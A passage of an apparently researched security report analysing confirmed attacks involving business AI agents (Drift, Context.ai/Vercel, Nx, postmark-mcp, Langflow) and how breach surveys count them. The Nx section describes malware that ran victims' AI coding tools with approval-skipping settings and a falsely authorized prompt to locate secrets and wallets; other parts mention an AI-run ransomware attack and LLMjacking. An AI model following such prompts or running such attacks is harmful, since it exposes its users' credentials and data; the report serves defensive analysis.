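According to Cloudflare's timeline, the thief also tried to check whether a customer's Cloudflare token was valid on 9 August, three days before the first login. The check failed. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from but says it may have come from an earlier Drift victim. If so, the thief was testing stolen credentials within about a day of the first known theft.

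### How many companies lost data

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations", which is the figure usually cited. That figure includes organizations without a proven loss. By early September, 22 companies, about 3% of Google's figure, had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). Some of the others may have lost nothing, and some may have told only their customers. Cloudflare also writes of hundreds of affected organizations, so "hundreds" seems safe, but 700 could be too high or too low.

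Using Drift on a website did not by itself expose a company's Salesforce records. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and said this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

The theft also put systems other than Salesforce at risk. Salesloft said in its first notice, and again in a later one, that customers without a Salesforce connection were not affected. On 28 August, Google reported that the thief had also used tokens from Drift Email, another part of the product, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. The software company Elastic investigated even though it had not been notified. It found one exposed mailbox, but its Salesforce system was untouched.

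### How the theft came to light

The thief deleted export jobs but could not delete Salesforce's logs, which Cloudflare used to reconstruct the attack. Larsen and colleagues told other customers to check their own logs for unusual activity by Drift's account, the text of the queries, and logins from the thief's IP addresses. They also published the names that the thief's software used when it connected, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which would be an unusual name for a website chat tool.

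*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes what Darktrace, a company that sells monitoring software, saw of the theft. At one US customer, an account logged in through the Drift application from a rare address while the same user was active elsewhere. The account then queried the tickets, started what was probably a bulk export, and deleted a job. The same sequence occurred at a second US customer a day later, all within a minute of the login. Darktrace's software recommended disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person's approval, which left little time to stop the activity.

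Most victims learned of the theft from their suppliers. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, at least two days after the last known theft. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim, six days after losing the data. Google published its report on 26 August, and the FBI issued its alert on 12 September.

Revoking the tokens ended the attacker's access to customers' Salesforce systems, but possibly not to Drift. Salesloft had told customers it saw no evidence of ongoing malicious activity. But Mandiant's final timeline extends to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline, and Foulger writes that the attacker created at least one new user account in early September. Salesloft's early assurances were wrong about which customers were at risk, and probably also about whether the intrusion was over.

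This breach is still much better confirmed than any prompt injection case. Salesloft admitted it, and the FBI described it in an official alert. Google's and Mandiant's findings are not fully independent, since Google owns Mandiant and Salesloft was paying Mandiant. But Cloudflare found activity in its own logs that matched Google's description.

This kind of theft is hard to keep quiet. Salesloft had to tell its customers in order to repair the damage, because their administrators had to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Those customers then had to warn their own customers. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most victims searched the stolen tickets and notified any customers whose secrets they found. Cloudflare informed its affected customers by email and through notices in their accounts, and published its full report on the incident the same day. Legal reporting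 duties can add to the pressure to disclose. Disclosure was probably also easier because each victim could point to a supplier's failure and to many other victims, although Cloudflare apologized for its own choice of tools.

None of this would necessarily happen after a successful injection against one company's assistant. No supplier would write to hundreds of customers, and the company might have no reason to check its logs. Token theft therefore probably makes up a larger share of publicly reported attacks than of all attacks.

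### Vercel and Context.ai

A second theft of this type became public in April 2026. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems. Vercel (2026) traces the intrusion to Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool one Vercel employee had been using.

Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the tool as a workspace where AI agents helped people make documents, presentations and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions.

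The attack went through several companies' systems:

1. In about February 2026, Lumma Stealer, a program that steals credentials, infected Context.ai, according to the security company Trend Micro.
2. An intruder got into Context.ai's AWS environment and probably copied users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March and stopped it.
3. The intruder apparently used one of the tokens to reach Vercel's Google Workspace, and took over the employee's account there.
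4. That gave them access to the employee's Vercel account, and from there to internal systems.
5. They decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it runs.

Vercel's term for the stolen variables, "non-sensitive", understates the danger because it covers any variable that a customer had not marked as sensitive. These could include keys, tokens and database passwords, which Vercel advised customers to replace. A thief with a database password can try it on the customer's database, much as the Drift thief tried the Cloudflare token.

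The two companies agree on the main events but stress different failures. Vercel emphasizes the break-in at Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings apparently allowed an employee to grant such broad access to a company account. Both failures seem to have been necessary for the attack. Neither company explains how a token for an office tool led to control of the whole Google account.

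Context.ai had also misjudged its own breach. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike in March, identified one affected customer, and shut down the AWS environment. It did not learn that users' tokens had probably been stolen until Vercel supplied information in April. The shutdown did not help Vercel, because the intruder had already taken the tokens.

Vercel gives no total for its affected customers. It first described "a limited subset" and later added a small number of accounts. It also found some compromised customer accounts that appeared unrelated to the incident, so counting every account it contacted would overstate the number affected. Vercel warned that the breach of Context.ai's app could affect hundreds of users at many organizations. It closed the incident on 16 October.

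| | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Public since | August 2025 | April 2026 |
| Source of the tokens | Drift's AWS account, after a break-in at Salesloft's GitHub account | Probably Context.ai's AWS environment |
| What the tokens opened | Customers' Salesforce systems and a few mailboxes | One Vercel employee's Google Workspace account |
| Steps from there to the data | None | Through the employee's Vercel account into internal systems |
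| Reach | Over 700 organizations potentially affected | Vercel and a limited number of its customers; hundreds of Context.ai users potentially affected |
| Data taken | Support tickets, contact details and any credentials in them | Environment variables |
| Confirmed by | Salesloft, Google, the FBI and named victims | Vercel and Context.ai |
| Level | 4 | 4 |

The Drift thief could repeat one simple method at hundreds of companies because each token gave direct access to a customer's data. At Vercel, the intruder used a token to get in but then had to find a path through the company's systems. Vercel judged the intruder highly sophisticated because they worked fast and knew its product well.

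### Supplier breach or attack on an agent

Many security specialists treat both cases as ordinary supplier breaches. Cloudflare called the Drift theft a supply chain attack on the links between businesses. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* describes the Vercel case as a double supply chain attack because it passed through Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers. Mandiant's annual report covers the Drift thief in a chapter on software suppliers and does not treat the theft as an attack on AI.

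A parallel series of thefts supports this view. The FBI says another group had been phoning companies' staff since October 2024 and posing as IT support. In some cases the callers persuaded an employee to approve a malicious app, often an altered version of a Salesforce data tool. Approval gave the app a valid token, which let the group export customer records in bulk. The result was much the same as in the Drift case, with no AI agent involved. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) found that attackers were still abusing trusted OAuth connections in mid-2026, through both phone calls and supplier breaches. A scripted chat tool could have held the same Salesforce token as Drift, and the token would have been just as useful to a thief.

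The opposing view is that these were attacks on agents because the attacker wanted the agent's standing access. Some coverage, including CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI*, described the Drift case this way. The permissions partly support this view. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but Drift's credential could list every kind of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system and export the text of its support tickets. Mandiant often found similarly excessive permissions elsewhere, such as a connection that only needed to read logs but could also delete stored data.

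Agents may well make this problem worse. A conventional program does a fixed set of tasks, so an administrator can work out which permissions it needs. That is harder for an agent whose user may ask for almost anything, and choosing "Allow All" is easier than trying to predict what it will need. This concern applies more to Context.ai than to Drift, because Context.ai was promoted for its agents' ability to act across a person's applications.

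Both cases still belong in a broad count of attacks on business agents, because in each the attackers got in by using the agent's access. Testing the agents only with malicious prompts would have found neither weakness.

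## Nx, postmark-mcp and Langflow: attacks on the software around agents

The attackers in the Drift and Vercel cases wanted credentials stored by an agent's maker. Other attackers have targeted the software that agents depend on or run alongside, such as the packages on a developer's machine, the connectors that carry out an agent's requests, and the servers where companies build agents. There is good evidence for three such attacks from 2025. Only one involved a malicious prompt, and that attack appears to be the source of a widely repeated claim that attackers injected prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations.

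### Nx and its victims' own AI tools

Nx is a free tool that programmers use to build and test JavaScript projects. It had about 4.6 million downloads a week in August 2025, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025).

The attack on Nx, like the one on Cline, began with a malicious title on the project's GitHub page, but no language model read this one. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, that the attacker proposed a code change and put shell commands in its title. One of Nx's automated jobs inserted the title into a command line without cleaning it, so the machine ran the commands. Cline's agent could in principle have ignored the malicious text, whereas the ordinary script at Nx ran it every time.

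The commands gave the attacker a GitHub token with write access. The attacker used it to replace a script in a copy of the code and start Nx's publishing job on that copy. The altered script then sent out the job's npm token, and the attacker deleted the traces.

The first infected version appeared on npm at 22:32 UTC on 26 August, and seven more followed within about two hours. npm removed them all at 2:44 a.m. Anyone who installed one on a Mac or Linux machine also ran the attacker's code, which worked like this:

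1. The malware collected the user's GitHub and npm tokens and the machine's environment variables.
2. It looked for three AI command-line tools: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. It started each one it found with a ready-made prompt, using settings meant to stop the tool from asking for approval.
3. The prompt asked the tool to search the machine for certain kinds of files, such as cryptocurrency wallets or configuration files, and to write their locations in a list.
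4. The malware opened the listed files itself and copied their contents.
5. If the user was logged in to GitHub's command-line program, the malware created a public repository (a project folder) in the user's account and uploaded everything to it.

The malware also added a shutdown command to the files that run when a user opens a new terminal window, which could lock developers out of their machines.

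### What the AI tools added

The AI tools did only the third step, and they often failed at it. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analyzes leaked data from more than a thousand victims, about half of whom had at least one of the three tools. Claude, the most common, refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini's default settings limit it to its working folder. Other tools had run out of credit or lacked a working login. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and found the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

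The attacker kept changing the prompt. One version told the tool that it was an authorized security tester. Wiz found that this wording led to refusals, so the false claim seems to have made the attack less effective.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches GitHub for leaked credentials, measured compliance differently. It found an AI tool on a third of the compromised systems. Of 366 systems where the malware targeted such tools, 95 (26%) produced the requested list. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals and suggests that these refusals may be a useful, if unintended, defense. Wiz's data suggest that many of the failures occurred because the tools had run out of credit.

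The two firms' results are hard to reconcile. Wiz reports that theft through the AI tools succeeded in "under a quarter of cases", but does not say whether that means all victims or only those with a tool. If it means all victims, the theft succeeded on up to half of the machines that had a tool. If it means only those with a tool, the rate is close to GitGuardian's. Wiz recovered files from 250 cases, which fits the first reading better. GitGuardian published its figure within two days of the attack and may have had a less complete sample.

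Even when the tools complied, they added little to what the malware stole. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the malware used the tools to take, and saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency. The attack leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets in all, so ordinary code must have collected most of them.

Attackers did the most damage with the stolen GitHub tokens, which they began using on 28 August to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 exposed repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian put the number at 10,767. Many contained further credentials. The malware had collected the tokens without using AI, so the attack would have been almost as harmful if none of the victims had an AI tool installed.

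Wiz sees two reasons an attacker might still want to use AI. A prompt can adapt to an unfamiliar machine, and malware that works in a new way may get past security products. But more things have to go right for the attack to work.

### "More than 90 organizations"

In February 2026 the security company CrowdStrike published its yearly threat report and announced in the press release that adversaries were "injecting malicious prompts into GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations" (CrowdStrike, 2026). A reader could easily take this to mean that outsiders had manipulated the AI assistants of 90 companies.

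CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) supports a much narrower claim. Its chapter on AI uses the number once, for "more than 90 customers" whose systems were running the malicious Nx code. The press release says the prompts were used to steal credentials and cryptocurrency, and the report describes the Nx attack the same way, so the two figures almost certainly refer to the same customers.

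CrowdStrike therefore counted customers with the malware, whether or not they had an AI tool it could use. The chapter does not give the number whose tools received a prompt or followed one, but the other two firms' measurements allow a rough guess. If each customer had one infected machine, GitGuardian's rates suggest that an AI tool produced the list at about 8 of the 90. Wiz's "under a quarter", applied to all victims, gives up to 22. The true number could be higher, because a company with several infected machines had more chances for a tool to produce the list.

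The press release also categorizes the Nx attack differently from the report. It lists the 90 organizations under the heading "AI Is the New Attack Surface". The report discusses Nx among the ways attackers use AI in their own operations, alongside scripts that criminals had a chatbot write. Its separate part on threats to AI systems covers postmark-mcp and Langflow but not Nx.

The report's finding on prompt injection is far more modest, and close to the opposite of what the press release suggests. The report mentions one reported case, in which a phishing email contained hidden text meant to confuse an AI system that sorts incoming mail. It says such techniques "have not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale".

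The Nx malware ran with the developer's own permissions, so it could already open any file the developer could. In an attack like EchoLeak, by contrast, an outsider has no access until the model follows a planted instruction. The Nx malware started the AI tool as the developer would have, so the tool treated the malicious prompt as the user's request. A filter that checks incoming emails and web pages for hidden instructions would have missed it. Blocking the package's installation script would have stopped the whole attack, including the part that used AI.

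"Prompt injection" usually refers to the way an attacker gets control, but in this case the attacker already had control before using the prompts. CrowdStrike's wording is still defensible in a loose sense, because the attacker wrote prompts for other people's AI tools without the owners' knowledge.

### The connector that copied outgoing mail

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. It offers an MCP connector that lets AI agents send messages and look up statistics. In 2025 somebody took the connector's code from GitHub and published it on npm under the name postmark-mcp. Postmark had never put its connector on npm and had nothing to do with the package.

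The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that blind-copied the attacker on every email the connector sent. These emails could include password resets, invoices and internal messages.

The security company Koi discovered the theft after its software, which monitors published packages for changes in behavior, flagged version 1.0.16. Koi's researchers then found the added line. The publisher did not answer Koi's questions but quickly deleted the package from npm. Deleting it stopped new installations but left existing copies running. By 26 September the package had an entry in a public database of malicious software, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

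Nobody knows how many companies had emails stolen. Koi estimated about 300 organizations by assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. It then assumed that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi said it could "only guestimate" the result.

The estimate is probably too high. ThaiCERT puts the package's total downloads before its removal at 1,643, barely more than the 1,500 Koi gives for a single week, so downloads cannot have stayed at 1,500 a week through all 16 versions. Some people must have downloaded only the clean versions, and, as with Cline, automated systems may have made some of the downloads. Koi also writes that all 1,500 weekly downloads were still compromised, although its advice limits the danger to version 1.0.16 and later.

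The package certainly contained malicious code, and both Postmark and CrowdStrike say it took users' emails. But Koi names no company that lost mail, and without an identified victim or a measured loss, the case reaches only level 3.

The agent wrote the email its user wanted and called the connector in the normal way, and the connector then added the extra address, so no one had to deceive a language model. The connector didn't instruct the model to copy mail anywhere. Koi warns that an AI will obey a tool that tells it to copy everything to a random address, which may be true of some agents. A conventional program using the same code would have leaked the same mail. An agent may have made the theft harder to notice, because it can send many messages without anybody looking at each one.

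Attackers have since used malicious packages on a larger scale. In June 2026 a North Korean group inserted a malicious package into at least 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI applications, according to CrowdStrike's (2026) announcement of its threat-hunting report.

### Break-ins through Langflow

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents by visually linking models, prompts, tools and company data. Teams can run it on their own servers. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) observes that an installation often begins as an internal prototype and later becomes reachable from the internet with little attention from security staff. An installation may hold keys for AI services and connections to databases.

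Before version 1.3.0, Langflow's code-checking feature accepted code without requiring a login. Paganini (2025), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, explains that a specially written request could make the server run an attacker's code. Attackers can exploit the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, without prompting a language model. Its severity score is 9.8 out of 10.

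CrowdStrike reports that many attackers have exploited the flaw since April 2025 to steal credentials, keep access to servers and install malware. They include the operators of the Cerber ransomware, who used the flaw to "distribute hundreds of ransom notes". Ransomware often leaves a note in every folder it encrypts, so hundreds of notes may not mean hundreds of victims.

CISA added the Langflow flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025. The official record, MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE* (2025), includes CISA's exploitation rating of "active", while the rating in EchoLeak's record is "none".

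CISA's list gives little reliable information about what happened after the break-ins, though. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), CISA's field for ransomware use is "Unknown", despite CrowdStrike's report on Cerber. GCVE also labels the CISA listing as a sign of "Successful Exploitation", with 80% confidence. The accounts of real ransomware attacks can support that label, but the listing alone can't, because CISA also accepts failed attempts as grounds for listing.

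The most detailed of these became public in July 2026, more than a year after the flaw did. SecurityWeek's *Agentic AI Used to Conduct Ransomware Attack via Langflow* describes how an attacker, named JadePuffer by the security company Sysdig, entered an organization's Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248. The attacker then stole credentials, moved deeper into the network, and encrypted and wiped a production database, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026).

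This case belongs here because of the server where the attack began, although the headlines focused on Sysdig's conclusion that a language model had run the whole operation. A human attacker could have exploited the same vulnerability, and the victim could have fixed it by installing an update.

### More Langflow flaws in 2026

By 27 August 2026, CISA's list included six Langflow flaws. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that Sysdig's decoy servers recorded attempts to use one of them, CVE-2026-33017, on 18 March, less than a day after its disclosure. CISA listed it a week later.

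ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports that in August CISA added CVE-2026-9198, which affects Langflow versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* warned that the flaw could give an outsider control of a server with default settings. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported the exploitation of another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, on 1 September. On 18 October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) was still reporting attempts against a critical Langflow flaw.

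Most of this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the 2025 flaw because it shows only attempted attacks. In late August, CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from machines on its network, saw requests from 275 internet addresses that matched an attack on CVE-2026-33497. A successful request would return the secret key Langflow uses to sign its login tokens, which would let the attacker forge an administrator's login. CrowdSec could not confirm that any of the requests had worked.

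The number of attackers is also uncertain. Of 251 addresses that CrowdSec examined over 30 days, 157 belonged to Amazon's cloud service in Dublin, so one person renting many machines may account for a large share. The traffic had mostly stopped by 30 August, but CrowdSec points out that the attacker may have finished collecting keys and be planning to use them later.

### Why investigators could confirm these attacks

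| Case | Route | Did the attacker deceive a model? | Evidence of harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Malicious package | Partly; one prompt falsely claimed permission, but the malware already had control | Nx's confirmation and victims' data in public repositories | 4 |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Malicious connector | No; the agent used the connector normally | Recovered code that copied mail; no named victim | 3 |
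| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248, from April 2025 | Conventional flaw in the software | No; the attacker bypassed the model | CrowdStrike's and Sysdig's accounts of ransomware | 4 |

In all three cases, investigators had something specific to search for. Each release of an npm package has its own version number, so a company can compare the versions installed on its machines with a list of bad ones. Nx published such a list, and OSV's entry gives 1.0.16 as the first malicious version of postmark-mcp. Companies could also search their mail logs for emails copied to the attacker's domain. Attacks on a Langflow flaw use requests that follow a recognizable pattern, so CrowdSec could write a rule to count them.

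Investigators can also recover and read malicious code. Anyone who obtains version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp can find the line that copies the mail without the attacker's cooperation or a victim's records. Several security firms examined the Nx malware separately and agreed on its main steps.

The prompts in the Nx malware were much less predictable. The attacker used at least three different wordings in one night, and the tools listed files on some machines and refused on others. Investigators could still recognize the attack because the prompts came inside identifiable packages, whereas an email that persuades an assistant to search a mailbox has no version number to identify it by.

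Investigators can't tell from the code alone how many victims an attack had. The postmark-mcp investigators had download counts, which include people who lost nothing, and CrowdSec had records of requests, which may all have failed. Investigators could count the Nx victims much better because the malware put the stolen data in public repositories whose names all began with "s1ngularity-repository". Wiz thinks the attacker chose this method to avoid setting up a server. If the malware had sent the data to a private server, outsiders might have been able to study the same code but had very little idea whose data had been stolen.

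Even the Nx count is incomplete. Wiz found that more than 1,700 users had leaked secrets, but the malware could upload data only from machines with a working login to GitHub's command-line program, so others may have run it without appearing in the data. Although the evidence was public, Wiz notified more than 50 large organizations and the vast majority replied that they had not known the attack affected them. Many of the repositories were in employees' own GitHub accounts, where their employers' logs did not record them.

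## What breach surveys and threat reports count

Annual breach reports could reveal attacks that victims have not made public, because they draw on confidential surveys or investigations of hundreds of victims. Several now include figures on AI, but these cover attacks on a company's AI, attacks made with AI and careless use of AI by staff. None of the headline figures covers only attacks on assistants and agents.

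### IBM's interviews with breached companies

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives a widely quoted figure for AI-related breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, held 3,470 interviews at 600 organizations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Interviewees at 13% of the organizations reported a security incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach, and those at another 8% were unsure.

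The 13% is a share of companies that had a breach, not of all companies. The headline of IBM's press release (2025) omits this: "13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications". The study excluded companies without a breach, so the figure can't show how likely an ordinary company is to suffer an AI breach.

IBM also defines a breach broadly, as an event in which confidential records are "potentially put at risk", so an incident can count without evidence that an outsider took or saw the records.

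An interview answer is much weaker evidence than an investigated case. Cloudflare used its logs to list what the Drift thief did in its Salesforce system, timing some actions to the second. Ponemon's interviewers asked chief executives, finance heads, IT staff and others what had happened at their companies. They collected nothing that would identify a company, so outsiders cannot check the answers. IBM acknowledges that some answers may be inaccurate and that the sample probably leans toward companies with mature security programs. It also says the sampling was not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

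Companies with an AI incident could choose more than one type. Supply chain compromise was the most common choice (30%), followed by model inversion (24%), model evasion (21%), prompt injection (17%) and data poisoning (15%). The model inversion figure is hard to believe. In a model inversion attack, an attacker reconstructs a model's training data by studying its answers. About 19 of the companies would have suffered one, yet none of the well-documented thefts from business AI systems in 2025 worked that way. Some interviewees may have picked the term because it sounded like what had happened to them, such as a chatbot revealing something it shouldn't have.

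Anonymity also has an advantage, because a company might tell a researcher about a prompt injection that it would never announce. The survey is therefore some evidence that unpublished cases exist, though it's poor evidence of how many.

### How 13% becomes 2%

IBM's 2025 results show how quickly the number falls as the definition narrows:

| Definition | Companies | Share of the 600 |
|---|---|---|
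| Had a data breach | 600 | 100% |
| Reported a breach involving an AI model or application | 78 | 13% |
| Named prompt injection as a type of incident | About 13 | 2.2% |
| Also reported unauthorized access to sensitive data | Perhaps 4 | 0.7% |
| The affected system was an assistant or agent | Unknown | Unknown |

The fourth row is a guess. Among all companies with an incident involving approved AI, 31% reported unauthorized access to sensitive data, and the calculation assumes the same rate for prompt injection. The third row may include minor incidents, such as a customer getting a public chatbot to misbehave.

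The unsure companies could change the result a good deal. There were about 48 of them, nearly four times the 13 that named prompt injection. If a quarter of them had suffered a prompt injection attack, the count would rise from 13 to about 25.

IBM's summary makes the AI incidents look more harmful than the detailed results do. According to the summary, 60% of the incidents led to "broad data compromise", but that answer doesn't appear in the detailed results. They list unauthorized access to sensitive data at 31% and loss of data integrity at 29%, which add up to 60%. If IBM got the 60% by adding these, it double-counted any company that gave both answers.

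### The rise to 21%

A year later, IBM (2026) reported that more than 20% of organizations had suffered a breach targeting AI models or applications. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the figure as 21%. The study covered 602 breached organizations between March 2025 and February 2026, so about 126 had an AI breach, up from 78 in the previous study.

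Part of this increase is probably real. The period includes the Drift and Nx thefts, and their victims would have had good reason to report a compromised application. But IBM recruits a different set of companies each year, and its categories seem to have changed. In 2026 the most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads, at 27% each. The 2025 breakdown had no category for misconfigurations. If none of the companies that reported misconfigurations would have been counted in 2025, the comparable figure for 2026 would be about 15%, only slightly higher than the year before.

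A misconfiguration can be as simple as a storage folder left open to the internet. If the folder held data for an AI project, the company could report a breach of its AI even though the attacker never touched a model. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) likewise attributes many AI-related breaches to weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than flaws in a particular model. The Drift and Langflow cases fit this pattern.

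The article gives an average cost of $5.89 million per prompt injection incident but not the number of companies that had one. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) repeated the figure, rounded to $6 million, also without a count. If the share was still 17%, the average would come from about 21 companies, and two or three expensive breaches could have raised it considerably.

### Figures that don't add up

IBM publishes two other AI figures, which measure different things:

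| What happened | 2025 | 2026 | Did somebody attack the company's AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% | Usually, though it may have been only the systems around it |
| Incident involving "shadow AI" | 20% | 43% | Not necessarily |
| Attackers used AI | 16% | About 25% | Not necessarily |

Shadow AI means AI that employees use without the company's approval. A salesperson who pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account can cause an incident without any attacker. In the third row, the attacker uses AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice on the phone, and the victim may have no AI.

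A single company can appear in all three rows, so adding the rows together (49% for 2025 and 89% for 2026) doesn't give the share of breaches in which AI played a part.

Even the third row's denominator is uncertain. IBM's 2026 headline refers to one in four *malicious* breaches, while Baker Donelson writes that more than one in four *organizations* experienced such an attack. The difference could be large, because only 51% of breaches in the 2025 study were malicious. The rest came from human error or IT failures.

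### Verizon's confirmed breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has a much larger sample and a stricter definition of a breach. Almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and insurers, supplied data on more than 31,000 security incidents. Over 22,000 of these were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents in which an unauthorized party definitely obtained data. A company that learned in June 2025 that EchoLeak had left its mailboxes exposed could arguably have reported a breach to IBM's interviewers, but exposure alone would not meet Verizon's definition.

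The incidents date from November 2024 through October 2025. Verizon groups them into patterns such as system intrusion, social engineering and denial of service, but has no pattern for attacks on AI systems. If IBM's 21% held for Verizon's sample, more than 4,600 of the breaches would involve the victim's AI. Readers couldn't identify these breaches because they would be spread across the existing patterns.

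The Drift theft, for example, is the largest documented theft through a business agent, but it doesn't count as an AI incident. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), a security practitioner's blog post, explains that Verizon treats it as a breach through third parties.

The AI findings in Verizon's summary cover other subjects, including how attackers and employees use AI. The findings on attackers draw partly on Anthropic's study of 832 Claude accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. The typical attacker in Verizon's data sought AI help with 15 known techniques. Verizon also found that 45% of employees now regularly use AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that source code was the material they most often submitted to outside AI services.

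The report's 45% figure for employees' AI use includes approved use, but Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that employees' use of unapproved AI had tripled to 45%.

The press release also states that 31% of breaches start with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world". That figure covers break-ins through any software flaw, whether or not anyone used AI to find or exploit it. The headline of Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) calls all of these breaches AI-related. It could lead readers to think that nearly a third of breaches involved AI, and perhaps that attackers targeted the victims' AI systems.

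### What investigators and threat hunters see

Mandiant's M-Trends 2026 draws on the firm's own investigations in 2025, so its evidence for individual cases is stronger than an interview answer. But Mandiant's clients are companies that called in investigators, and companies would rarely do that over one email leaked by an employee's assistant. Like Verizon, Mandiant doesn't classify the Drift theft as an attack on AI.

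CrowdStrike's 2026 Threat Hunting Report, published in August, draws on the firm's monitoring of customers' systems and on its analysts, who track more than 290 named attacker groups. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) says the report covers the 12 months to 30 June and uses a new method. Earlier editions counted only intrusions in which a person was typing commands, while this one also counts automated attacks. Total intrusions rose by about 4%, but the new method makes that figure hard to compare with earlier ones.

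In its announcement, CrowdStrike describes AI as a target and cites poisoned software packages, the abuse of companies' language models and attacks on AI infrastructure. The announcement gives no separate number for attacks on assistants or agents.

The main example of abuse is the theft of computing services. In May 2026, an attacker with a stolen identity at a cloud provider's customer gained administrator privileges, filled in the form needed to unlock the provider's AI models, and sent almost 200,000 requests in two minutes. This practice, called LLMjacking, can leave the victim with a large bill, but it doesn't require the thief to deceive an assistant or read any company mail.

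According to SiliconANGLE, techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the techniques from MITRE's AI attack catalog that CrowdStrike observed. This is a share of techniques, not of intrusions or victims. One attacker could account for many observations, and stealing access to a model to use it at someone else's expense could be counted the same way as an attack on a company's own agent.

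In SiliconANGLE's account, the closest thing to an attack on an agent happened on one of CrowdStrike's decoy systems, so no real company lost anything. Someone tried to install a malicious MCP connector setting that would have read the machine's environment variables and sent configuration data to an outside address.

CrowdStrike says that detection leads triggered by AI agents *grew* at 2.5 times the rate of those triggered by people. SiliconANGLE instead writes that they now *arrive* at 2.5 times the rate, which would make them a large majority. Under CrowdStrike's wording, they could still be a small but fast-growing minority. A lead is only something for an analyst to look into, and a company's own agent could trigger one by doing legitimate work in an unusual way.

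| Source | Sample | AI incidents covered | Main figure | Attacks on assistants and agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | 600 breached organizations | Incidents on AI models or applications that led to a breach | 13% | Not separated; 17% of the 13% named prompt injection |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 breached organizations | Breaches targeting AI models or applications | 21% | Not separated; average cost given for prompt injection |
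| Verizon, 2026 | Over 22,000 confirmed breaches | Attackers' and employees' use of AI | 45% of employees use AI regularly | No pattern of their own |
| CrowdStrike, August 2026 | Customers' systems and over 290 tracked groups | Attacks that use AI or target it | 16% of observed AI attack techniques involved model access | No separate figure in the announcement |

### Incident collections

Readers can open each entry in a public collection of AI incidents and judge it. The totals are less useful, because incidents of very different sizes can each count as one entry. The AI Incident Database gives the Grok and Bankr theft, which involved one wallet, its own incident number. A single entry for Drift would count the same, although it would cover hundreds of companies.

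A total also can't show how strong the evidence is for each entry. The OECD's monitor and the table in *The Promptware Kill Chain* both include demonstrations, so anyone using either to count attacks would first have to check each entry and remove the demonstrations.

### Injection tools for sale

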